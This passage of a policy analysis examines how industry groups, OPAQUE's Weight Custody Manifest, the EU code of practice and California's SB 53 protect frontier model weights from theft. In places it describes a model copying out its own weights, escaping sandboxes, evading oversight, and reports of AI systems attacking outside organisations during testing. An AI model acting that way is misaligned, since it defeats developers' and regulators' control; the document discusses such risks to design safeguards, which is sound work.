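The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has a broader membership. It started in 2024 under OASIS Open, a standards consortium. Cisco's list of founders includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as PayPal and the security firm Wiz. CoSAI (2026) announced in February that Meta had joined.

CoSAI's work on weights is mostly about tampering. Its *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) warns that a malicious insider could alter stored weights and so affect many products built on the model. It recommends that developers sign checkpoints cryptographically and verify them before use, an idea that CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) develops. A signature reveals whether someone has changed a file, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying it, and a stolen copy would still carry a valid signature. Some of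 CoSAI's other recommendations, such as strict access limits and tamper-evident logs, also help against theft.

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) is more useful for copies that the developer doesn't hold. It assigns each component of an AI system exactly one accountable party. If Marlow rented servers to run M, the cloud company would be accountable for securing the infrastructure, and whoever ran the model there would be accountable for keeping it in an isolated environment. A drafter could use this division to decide whom to bind. The framework doesn't specify how well each party must protect its part, because the controls it mentions only illustrate how a party might do its job and "are not requirements."

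Google, a CoSAI member, also donated the data behind its Secure AI Framework to the group in September 2025, according to CoSAI's *News & Blogs*. In that framework, Google describes theft by insiders and by outsiders who have taken over insiders' accounts, and lists inventories of models and data, access control, and secure development tools as controls. Google considers a model's size no major obstacle to stealing it, whereas RAND counts the size of frontier weights as an advantage for defenders. Both can be right because the framework covers generative models in general, many of which are small. But a frontier developer that relied on Google's framework might overlook the value of limiting outgoing data.

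Most of the 2026 publications listed in CoSAI's review of its second year (CoSAI, 2026) concern AI agents. This probably reflects its membership. Each sponsor has one vote on the board that approves publications (CoSAI, *Mission and Scope*), and many sponsors worry more about using AI safely than about guarding frontier weights. CoSAI does plan a maturity model for the integrity of AI models and data, which companies may be able to measure themselves against, though again mainly on tampering.

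### The Cloud Security Alliance

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit best known for its security controls for cloud services, has written a similar catalogue for AI. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) explains how companies that develop, train and distribute models can implement each control in its 18 domains. Of the groups' documents, it comes closest to a full control checklist for developers. However, the guidelines are recommendations, and they cover every kind of model provider, including companies that only adapt someone else's model. The Alliance arranges them by subject, so a drafter would still have to decide which controls and settings would stop a given attacker.

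| Publication | Attackers or threats | Controls | Common minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, security brief | Insiders and general threats, not graded by capability | Recommended | None |
| CoSAI, supply chain | Mainly tampering, including by insiders | Recommended, some in firm wording | None |
| CoSAI, shared responsibility | Examples only | Illustrations | None; assigns accountability |
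| Google, entry on model theft | Insiders and outsiders with hijacked accounts | Three, in general terms | None |
| Cloud Security Alliance, guidelines for model providers | Arranged by subject | Recommended, in 18 domains | None |

### Information-sharing centres

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), where companies exchange warnings about attacks. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one for AI. In February 2026, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and had no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). A private body had already launched under the name AI-ISAC in December 2023, according to a press release in Kalkine Media, *New Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing Analysis Center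 (AI-ISAC) Launches* (2023). IT-ISAC, the existing centre for the information technology industry, argued for using existing centres in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*.

The government has since set up a different group. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported in July that AI developers would tell providers of essential services, such as hospitals and banks, about software vulnerabilities found by advanced AI. This protects the public from what models can do, but it helps protect the models themselves only where developers use the same vulnerable software.

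Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that the Open Secure AI Alliance planned a private exchange called the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Such an exchange would be most useful for protecting model weights if it covered attempted thefts, suspicious job applicants and compromised suppliers. Developers would learn from these warnings which attackers to expect, but they would not be required to withstand those attackers.

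### A specification for weights on a customer's hardware

The Weight Custody Manifest is far more precise than any of these guidelines. OPAQUE, a confidential computing vendor, released it in September 2026 as a preview of an open standard. In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, Pogorelec (2026) explains that some customers want to run frontier models on infrastructure they control. Once the weights leave the developer's servers, the developer has a contract but no technical way to enforce it.

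Suppose a bank wants to run M on its own servers. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an article by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, and Pogorelec's report together give the steps:

1. Marlow encrypts M and approves one version of the software that will run it. The manifest identifies the weights, the approved software and the hardware evidence the bank must supply. Marlow signs it, as does the custodian, the organisation that controls release of the decryption key.
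2. The bank starts the software in a trusted execution environment, which uses the processor's hardware to isolate a program from the rest of the machine. The software asks the custodian's key broker for a challenge that works only once, so nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. The hardware produces signed evidence of what is running. This evidence, called an attestation, ties together the challenge, a cryptographic fingerprint of the software and a temporary public key. If the manifest requires it, the AI chip supplies evidence too.
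4. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, confirms that the evidence is fresh and that nobody has revoked it, and compares the fingerprint with the approved one. If anything fails to match, it withholds the key.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only that running copy of the software can open it. Someone who merely passes on the bank's evidence gets nothing readable.
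6. The software must renew its permission at set intervals. If the permission lapses, the software has to stop serving M and wipe the key.

OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration proves much less because it runs the broker and the bank's software as a single ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. In Siddique's run, the broker released the placeholder key for the approved fingerprint and refused it for a changed one. All 91 checks in the public test suite passed, but they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of AI chips. Anyone can therefore confirm that the logic works as written, but confirming that real hardware keeps M secret requires separate tests on the machines the bank will use. Siddique describes the suite as a self-test,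 "not independent certification".

Even if the check works perfectly, a fingerprint shows only which software is running, not whether it is safe. If Marlow approved a version that could export the weights, the bank could export them. The broker also cannot distinguish a genuine machine from an attacker who has extracted the signing key from a chip. That matters because Siddique describes the manifest as protecting "the model from the customer", and a customer with the servers in its own building is well placed to attack the chips physically. The manifest should make theft harder for the bank's administrators and for hackers who enter its network. A state that controls the building would be much harder to stop, and OPAQUE itself points to documented physical attacks on such chips.

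The manifest is still a promising model for a legal control. RAND treats installation on another organisation's premises as a separate setting that needs protection, and the manifest is a concrete way to protect weights there. A law could require weights on a customer's hardware to stay encrypted until an independent check confirms the hardware and software, without requiring OPAQUE's format.

### Vendors, low minimums and competition law

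OPAQUE would gain if a law required its format. TRACE, a specification for recording evidence about running AI systems, raises the same conflict of interest. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), OPAQUE, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute developed it, and AMD and Intel make processors that can supply this kind of evidence. The foundation will provide neutral governance, and CoSAI will host the technical work. That reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, since both bodies depend on companies in the industry. Excluding vendors would be a mistake, because they often know their technology best. A drafter can instead ask whether a competitor could build a compatible product and whether another technique could meet the same objective.

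Companies have swayed votes on industry standards before. A private association writes the US National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 the association considered approving plastic conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit and their allies recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that this campaign was not immune from antitrust law. A chip maker or a supplier of encryption devices could use the same tactic on a security code for weights if it could recruit enough voters.

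A group that needs its members' agreement may also settle for what they already do. The Forum's brief fits this pattern because it documents shared practice and leaves out most of the protections specific to weights. Agreement is likely to be hardest at SL4 and SL5. A list of current practices can still help a developer with poor security catch up, but it becomes harmful if a legislator mistakes it for a list of the protections that the most dangerous models need.

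Competition law restricts what members can agree. If Marlow and four rivals promised each other not to release any model until all had reached SL4, a court might treat this as competitors limiting supply, whatever their motive. Exchanging warnings is legally safer. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats for security purposes, but it does not permit price-fixing, boycotts or the exchange of future competitive plans. In mid-November 2026 the law was close to expiring, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Groups that wanted a joint commitment to delay models would face less legal risk if a government imposed the delay.

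### How shared practice gains legal weight

A voluntary document can gain legal force without any change to its text, for example when a statute refers to "industry-consensus best practices". California's law for frontier developers does this by requiring large developers to explain how they incorporate such practices. Under such a clause, Marlow must address the practices publicly and truthfully, but it may still be free to explain why it follows only some of them.

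A stricter statute could require developers to follow industry consensus, but a court would then have to decide whose consensus counts. The Forum represents a handful of frontier developers, while CoSAI represents many companies that will never train a frontier model. If the court chose the Forum's brief, Marlow could argue that an inconvenient recommendation did not apply to its situation, because the brief allows for such exceptions. This soft wording is harmless in a voluntary guide but would make a legal duty very hard to enforce.

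The statute must also deal with revisions. If it refers to the practices "as amended", the group can change companies' legal duties without a vote in the legislature, and its members can weaken a rule they find expensive. If it refers to one dated edition, the duty stays under public control but goes out of date. A regulator could approve each new edition before it takes effect, which would still allow fairly quick updates and give outsiders a chance to object.

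Shared practice can also matter in court when no statute mentions it. Someone harmed by a stolen model might sue Marlow for failing to take reasonable care, and both sides would cite what other developers do. Falling below common practice would hurt Marlow's case, but matching it would not guarantee a win. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, even though most tug owners did not yet supply them. By the same reasoning, a court could find that every frontier developer had been too slow to adopt an affordable protection, such as a limit on outgoing data.

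## The European Union's code of practice: from a named level to a self-chosen goal

The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and an official but voluntary code of practice describes one way to provide it. Two drafts of the code called for protecting model weights at RAND's SL3. The final text lets each company state which attackers it intends to stop, although the glossary sets a minimum that closely matches RAND's OC3.

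### From the AI Act to the code

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. Systemic risks arise from the most advanced capabilities and could significantly damage the EU's market or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

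Article 55 doesn't define "adequate". Recital 115, an explanatory passage with no binding force of its own, mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised access and theft, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. A security team could not tell from this whether it has to stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is more definite. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote it, and the final version came out in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with Article 55, though under its own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that don't sign have to comply in another way, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests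 for information* (2026). In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggests that these companies compare their own measures with the code's and explain the gaps, so the code can influence even companies that rejected it.

The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises the providers. Their duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models and restrict access to the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The evaluation unit had 36 people just before these powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

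Most of the large Western developers have signed the code. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list. In July 2026 OpenAI explained how its safety and security work fits the code, as Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

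### What changed between the drafts

The first draft covered safety and security in a single measure. Respondents asked for more concrete requirements, so the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), published in December 2024, named a RAND level. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), published in March 2025, kept the level but changed its meaning.

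| | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required protection | In line with the RAND SL3 benchmark | At least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent | Enough to meet the provider's own Security Goal |
| Minimum attackers | Well-resourced non-state actors and insiders | The same, with AI systems as possible insiders | Non-state groups of a defined size, human and AI insiders, and any other expected attackers |
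| State attackers | Encourages SL4 or higher if the provider expects them | Requires at least SL4 or equivalent if the provider reasonably foresees OC4 attackers | The goal must include them if they are "expected" |
| Listed controls | Minimum list | Examples | Defaults that a provider may replace |
| NIST control numbers | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the provider protects | Weights and associated assets, such as algorithmic insights | Weights and associated assets, including training data and code | Models and their physical infrastructure |

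RAND's benchmarks are lists of controls, while its levels describe attackers. By using the word "benchmark", the second draft therefore pointed to a list of controls, and it added its own list of measures that each signatory's protection "will include". The third draft replaced "benchmark" with "security goal" and let a signatory choose other measures if they met the SL3 goal.

Both drafts required security measures to match technical standards, and for some measures they gave NIST's control numbers, including CA-8(2), for exercises that imitate real attackers, and PM-12, for an insider threat programme. Neither control is in any of NIST's baselines, so without these references a company following a baseline could have missed them. The final text has no control numbers and still requires "frequent red-teaming as appropriate", but it is less precise about what the testers must do.

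The second draft also proposed numerical targets. One required 100% of the copies and versions of unreleased weights to have the listed protections. An assessor can check a figure like that if the company knows where all its copies are. The third draft dropped all such targets. Elsewhere in that draft, the chairs explained that companies could game some of them by meeting the number without achieving its purpose.

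### Why the named level disappeared

The reasons for the earlier changes are on record. The second draft named SL3 because respondents wanted more concrete measures, and it noted that feedback on the level was expected. In the third draft's security section, the chairs wrote that they had switched to an "outcome-based approach" built on the SL3 goal because respondents had found the measures too prescriptive. After comments about proportionality, they also let signatories prioritize riskier models, such as later checkpoints over earlier ones.

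The last and largest change, from SL3 to a goal that each provider sets, seems to have no published explanation. The drafts included notes on what had changed and why, but the final chapter has none. The following is therefore guesswork based on the texts.

One plausible reason is that the third draft's requirement might have been impossible to meet. Any signatory that reasonably foresaw OC4 attackers had to meet at least SL4 or an equivalent, and a leading developer could hardly claim not to foresee them. Yet an illustrative example in the same draft stated that measures meeting SL4 "do not yet exist", so a company that signed and honestly said it foresaw such attackers could have been in breach immediately.

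SL3 may also have been a problem, because few companies would volunteer for a code they were already breaking. Thiergart estimates that most frontier developers had not yet reached SL3 in May 2025.

The drafters may also have wanted to avoid tying an EU text to a report by RAND, a private American organisation that had said its report was not a compliance regime. The glossary supports this guess, because it leaves out RAND's label for the attackers but keeps almost all of RAND's definition.

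### The minimum in the glossary

Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to define a Security Goal that specifies the attackers its protections are meant to stop. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The glossary prevents signatories from defining these terms however they like.

"Non-state external threats" are operations by attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. This matches RAND's OC3 for outsiders, except that the budget is in euros. The glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum required, so a signatory can add other attackers to its goal but can't leave these out.

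The code's definition of insiders covers senior managers, senior researchers, industrial spies who have got themselves hired, and a model that tries to copy out its own weights. It is broader than RAND's in that it puts no upper limit on an insider's skill or backing, whereas RAND's OC3 has a limit on resources. Read literally, the code's definition includes an engineer working for a foreign intelligence service.

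The code is weaker than SL3 on how well the protections must work. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" its attackers, which is vague but describes a result. A Security Goal only names the attackers that the protections are "intended" to stop. The required strength comes instead from Measure 6.2, which obliges signatories to meet the goal, and Commitment 6, which obliges them to keep the systemic risks from theft "acceptable". Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it must justify them and leave a safety margin.

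### Objectives and default controls

Appendix 4 of the code turns the goal into 25 objectives in five parts. Each objective comes with a default control.

| Part of Appendix 4 | Objectives | One objective | Its default control |
|---|---|---|---|
| General security | 4 | Prevent unauthorised access to the network | Strong identity checks, including multifactor authentication |
| Unreleased parameters | 6 | Account for every stored copy | A secure register of all devices and locations |
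| Interfaces to parameters | 4 | Reduce the risk of exfiltration | Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on output rate |
| Insider threats | 4 | Reduce the risk that a model copies itself out | Sandboxes, which isolate the model from other systems |
| Assurance | 7 | Validate the protections against insiders | Periodic integrity tests of staff |

This is the hybrid form of duty, which sets an objective and a default but allows substitutes for the default. The code also does better than the general security standards on the six protections that matter particularly for weights, because it has a default for each of them, from a register of copies to containment of the model.

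But the code leaves most of the settings open. It specifies encryption with at least 256-bit security and a review of access rights at least every six months, but sets no maximum for outgoing data or for the number of people who can read the weights directly. Several defaults, including confidential computing and outside security reviews, apply only "as appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for reducing systemic risk, so inconvenience alone should not justify skipping a control.

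A developer can use the Security Goal to choose some of the missing settings. Suppose Marlow, the invented developer whose model M fills two terabytes, limits the output of its weight store to 100 gigabytes a day. That is a rate limit, as the default suggests, but a thief who controlled the interface could take the whole file in 20 days. The attackers described in the glossary work for several months, so the limit would contribute little to meeting the goal.

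A signatory may replace a default measure with one that achieves the same objective, without an outside assessor's prior agreement. Many objectives are also loosely worded, such as "reduction of the risk of model parameter exfiltration", which almost any measure would achieve to some degree. The AI Office would have to judge a substitute against both the objective and the attackers in the Security Goal.

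Signatories may also introduce the measures in stages as a model's capabilities grow, which is reasonable for an early checkpoint that can't yet do much. The commitment covers the model's whole life, until somebody makes the parameters public or the company securely deletes them. Small companies may shorten their reports, but Commitment 6 does not exempt them.

### What the provider has to report

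A signatory describes its security in a Model Report, which it must give to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. The report must be unredacted unless national security law requires redactions.

Under Measure 7.3, the report states the Security Goal, lists every security measure in place and explains how the measures meet the goal. The company must also say how far the measures align with international standards or other guidance, and RAND's 2024 report is the only example the code names. RAND's levels therefore serve as a point of comparison, and a company can report that it falls short of SL3 and still argue that it meets its goal. The company must also justify every substitute for a default control and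 attach any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows.

One weakness is timing, because M's weights may have been worth stealing for months before Marlow releases M and files its report. The AI Office can learn something earlier from the company's Safety and Security Framework, a general plan for all its models that describes the security measures for each level of risk and estimates when the company will reach the next level. A company launching its first covered model must finalise its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before the launch.

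The code sets a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which include theft of weights and a model's escape with its own weights. A signatory must report such a breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, whereas Anthropic has proposed 15 days for reporting stolen weights. The public may learn much less, because a signatory publishes summaries of its framework and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove details that would help an attacker.

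### Two providers with different goals

Suppose Marlow has a competitor, Halden. Both have signed the code, and their models are equally good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Marlow sets its goal at the minimum, which covers insiders and non-state groups as the glossary defines them. It doesn't include state groups because it has never detected an attack by one. It has most of the default controls, but its chips don't support confidential computing, so it instead keeps the servers in locked cages that nobody may enter alone.

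The AI Office could easily object to the substitute. Confidential computing is meant to prevent unauthorised access to parameters while the model runs, and the cages would not stop a remote administrator from reading the parameters from memory. Marlow has strengthened its protection against physical intrusion, which is a different objective. Marlow would need a measure that stops a remote administrator, or evidence that it has blocked every route by which an administrator could read the memory.

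Marlow's choice of attackers is harder to challenge. The goal must include other "expected" attackers, but the code doesn't say whose expectation counts, so Marlow could say that it expects none. The AI Office could reply that Marlow has to take M's capabilities into account, that a tool for breaking into computers is plainly attractive to intelligence services, and that the best state groups often escape detection.

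The AI Office could also use the requirement that risks be acceptable. Suppose Marlow calculates a 2% yearly risk of theft by the attackers its goal covers. If two OC4 operations a year also target M, and each has an independent 30% chance of success, the total yearly risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.7², or about 52%. These figures are invented, but they show how a company could report a low risk by leaving out the attackers most likely to succeed.

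Halden includes OC4 groups in its goal. It plans to install hardware that limits outgoing data, but the equipment will not arrive for nine months, so it calls the measure "staged" in its report. The AI Office could object that the code ties staging to the model's capabilities, not to delivery dates. If Halden's current model is already dangerous enough to justify the goal, Halden isn't meeting it.

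Halden is probably better protected than Marlow, but only Halden has a clear gap between its goal and its measures. Letting companies choose their own goals can therefore put those that aim higher at a disadvantage. Halden's lawyers might advise it to adopt Marlow's goal and treat the extra protection as more than the goal requires. Halden could instead set its goal in two stages, promising to stop OC3 groups now and OC4 groups once a model reaches a stated level of capability. The AI Office would then have to ask why the present model falls below that level.

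The AI Office could reduce the incentive to set a low goal by giving Halden a deadline for the hardware and requiring Marlow to justify with evidence its decision to leave out state groups. The code's principle of proportionality allows this but does not guarantee it.

A similar question arises for Anthropic. Its August 2026 risk report put sophisticated insiders outside the scope of its current safeguards, but the code's definition of insider threats does not exclude them. Anthropic may have set a broader Security Goal in its report to the AI Office, in which case the question is whether its safeguards meet that goal.

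### The exemption for models weaker than an open one

Commitment 6 doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The reasoning is sound, because a thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. If open models stay only months behind the best closed ones, a closed model that stops improving could lose its protection under the code within a year of its release.

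The word "capabilities" is ambiguous. Suppose an open model is better than M at programming and hacking, but M is better at designing viruses. If the comparison uses an average score, M might be exempt even though a bioterrorist would still want to steal it. If M is exempt only when it is weaker in every relevant ability, it stays covered. The code instructs readers to interpret it in light of reducing systemic risk, which favours the stricter reading, but a company that would benefit from the looser one could argue for it.

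The code has a better test in another appendix. To treat one model as being as safe as another for a particular risk, a signatory must show that the first scores no higher than the second on all the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and must allow for measurement error. The exemption from Commitment 6 has no such test or margin for error, and it does not require the AI Office's agreement. A revised code could use this test for the exemption too, applying it separately to cyber, biological and other risks.

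The exemption also doesn't depend on how the open model became public. If a thief stole Halden's model and posted it online, every weaker model would become exempt from Commitment 6. This is consistent with the exemption's reasoning, since anyone could then download Halden's model, but it means one company's failure can end several others' security commitments.

An exempt model can still contain secrets, such as an architecture that Marlow also uses in its newest model. Article 55 has no matching exemption, so the AI Office could argue that Marlow must still give the exempt model some protection, but it could not rely on the code to support that argument.

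### Algorithmic insights left out

The second draft covered weights and "associated assets such as unreleased algorithmic insights". The third draft defined associated assets as any information critical to training the model, such as insights, training data or training code. It required SL3 protection for all of it. The final commitment covers models and their physical infrastructure, and the part of Appendix 4 on unreleased parameters covers only those parameters.

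Some of the earlier wording remains in the glossary, which defines the exfiltration of weights as access to or transfer of "weights or associated assets". A signatory might therefore have to report the theft of its training code within five days, although the code of practice never specifically required it to protect that training code. The final text doesn't define associated assets, so it is uncertain whether this duty applies.

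The omission matters because stolen insights can be as useful as stolen weights to a thief with enough chips. The thief can use the insights to train a new model, and perhaps to improve later ones. Some of the code's measures protect insights indirectly, since multifactor authentication and prompt software updates defend the whole network. Measures that rely on the weights being large don't protect insights. If Marlow limited output to five gigabytes a day, a 50-megabyte archive of training code would use 1% of the daily allowance.

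Under the third draft, a signatory that tried to bring its algorithmic insights up to "SL3" would have had to work out for itself what that meant. In March 2025, SL3 described how to protect weights, and RAND didn't publish its separate scale for algorithmic insights until 2026.

The drafters may have dropped associated assets for that reason, though they have not said so. They may also have relied on the wording of Article 55, which mentions the model and its infrastructure but not the knowledge behind them. Recital 115 supports including them, since it lists algorithms and data sets among the things to secure. There is also a practical argument for the narrower text. Researchers need to discuss insights to use them, and they take much of what they know with them when they change employers. Rules strict enough to stop this could slow research far more than a limit on who can copy a file.

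A revised code could use RAND's newer scale to set separate goals for the two assets, such as protecting weights against OC3 groups and insights against OC2 attackers. That would restore some protection without guarding every conversation between researchers as strictly as access to the weight store. The goal for insights would also need its own controls, such as limits on who can read research notes or the full training code.

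### Enforcement and revision up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The subjects included the protection of weights. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026) that the Commission mainly wanted to know how developers prevent humans or AI from stealing the model. It also asked about the physical protection of infrastructure.

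Virkkunen didn't name the companies, but said some providers hadn't received a request because they had already been in close contact with the Commission. A company that doesn't answer can expect a further request, and then a fine if it still doesn't respond. The AI Office can therefore fine a company for not responding without first proving that its security is inadequate.

In October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI systems attacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. The first of three topics Virkkunen listed was security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Such environments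 correspond to the sandboxes in Appendix 4, which are meant to stop a model from taking its own weights.

These cases may also test how far the Act reaches. The incidents happened while the companies were testing their models, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts such testing beyond the AI Office's powers. If they are right, a similar argument could apply to the weights of a model that a company has not yet put on the market, which may be the most valuable weights it has.

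The code, by contrast, requires signatories to protect a model throughout its life, including development before release, and names a lack of infrastructure security as a possible source of systemic risk. But the code is voluntary and can't extend the Act. If a court took the lawyers' view, the promise to protect a model before release would remain in the code, but the AI Office might have no power to enforce it.

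As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have issued any fine or order concerning the security of weights, or to have revised the code's security commitment. The drafters expected the AI Office to review the code regularly, but the third draft said that signatories would have to sign any update. A company that disliked a stricter Security Goal could therefore decline it and try to show compliance with Article 55 in another way. The drafters also saw the code as an interim measure before a harmonised European standard for general-purpose models, which could later replace it.

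The Commission can clarify the existing text faster than it can replace it. In October 2026 it published a legal analysis of Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) interprets the commitment's wording and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a detailed checklist. A similar report on Commitment 6 could explain when a provider should expect state attackers, how to compare a closed model with an open one, and what evidence a company needs to replace a default control.

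## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The EU code requires each signatory to specify which attackers it intends to stop. The laws passed in California, New York and Illinois require less. They make the largest frontier developers publish how they secure unreleased weights and then do what they have published, but none sets a level of protection. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws and groups their contents under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

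### Whom California's SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

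Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Only a "large frontier developer" must publish its security practices. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Lawmakers raised this figure from $100 million in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

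The revenue test can exempt the developer of a highly capable model from the security requirements. Suppose a start-up raises billions from investors and trains a model as capable as Marlow's M, but has not yet sold anything. It would have to publish a short report when it released the model and tell the state about serious incidents, but it would not have to describe or follow any security practices. The section on penalties mentions only large frontier developers, so the start-up would face no fine under SB 53 even if it failed to report. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds and limit their main penalties in the same way.

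### A duty to publish and follow a framework

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

The clause covers theft and tampering by both insiders and outsiders. It also applies before a model's release, which the EU's AI Act may not. But it doesn't cover algorithmic insights, and it is unclear whether a model that copies out its own weights counts as an "internal party". Another of the ten subjects, models that get around oversight during internal use, may cover that case.

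SB 53 sets no minimum for these practices. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and calls for developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Marlow could comply by describing protection at SL1 and providing it. The legislature declared in the law's findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the findings impose no duty.

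SB 53 lets a company choose its own safeguards and then requires it to have them, which is more than a pure disclosure duty but less than a security standard. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, describes the disclosures as "more high level" than those the EU requires, but says that the public can read them.

### What makes a published promise enforceable

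California's attorney general can seek a penalty when a large frontier developer fails to comply with its own framework, without having to prove a theft. The attorney general can also act if the developer makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. The developer has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but this doesn't excuse a failure to follow the framework.

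The value of these powers depends on how the company words its promises. Marlow might publish any of these:

| Marlow's promise | Could a reader tell which attacker it would stop? | Could the attorney general show a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| "We protect our weights with industry-leading security." | No | Only in an extreme case |
| "Our security is designed to stop OC3 groups." | Yes | Only with expert evidence about the design |
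| "Two people approve every change to the software that guards our weights." | No | Yes, from the approval records |

The public learns most from the second promise, while the third is easiest to enforce. A useful framework would contain both kinds, but Marlow's lawyers may prefer the first because each precise promise gives the attorney general another way to prove a breach.

Marlow can also withdraw a promise without permission. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. For example, it could stop requiring a second approver on 1 March and tell the public on 31 March. Customers and journalists could criticise the change, but nothing in SB 53 lets the attorney general reject the new framework for being weaker.

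The law lets companies redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Redaction is sensible for details such as the amount of outgoing data that triggers an alarm. But a company could also try to redact the list of attackers it can't stop, on the grounds that publishing it would help those attackers. Readers would then lose the information they most need to compare developers.

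The attorney general may have trouble discovering that a company has broken its promises, because SB 53 provides for no audits or routine inspections. Employees are the most likely source of that information. If staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents report a violation, the law bars the company from punishing them. An earlier version also protected contractors, but lawmakers removed that protection, so a technician employed by an outside data-centre company would have to rely on other laws.

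Penalties under SB 53 depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. However, SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. If Marlow promised to review its access log every day and skipped 100 days, a court might count one violation or 100, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $100 million.

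### When a company has to report stolen weights

Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or theft, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". But a theft could also become reportable if it led to a catastrophe as the law defines it, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without human supervision, causing more than $1 billion of damage.

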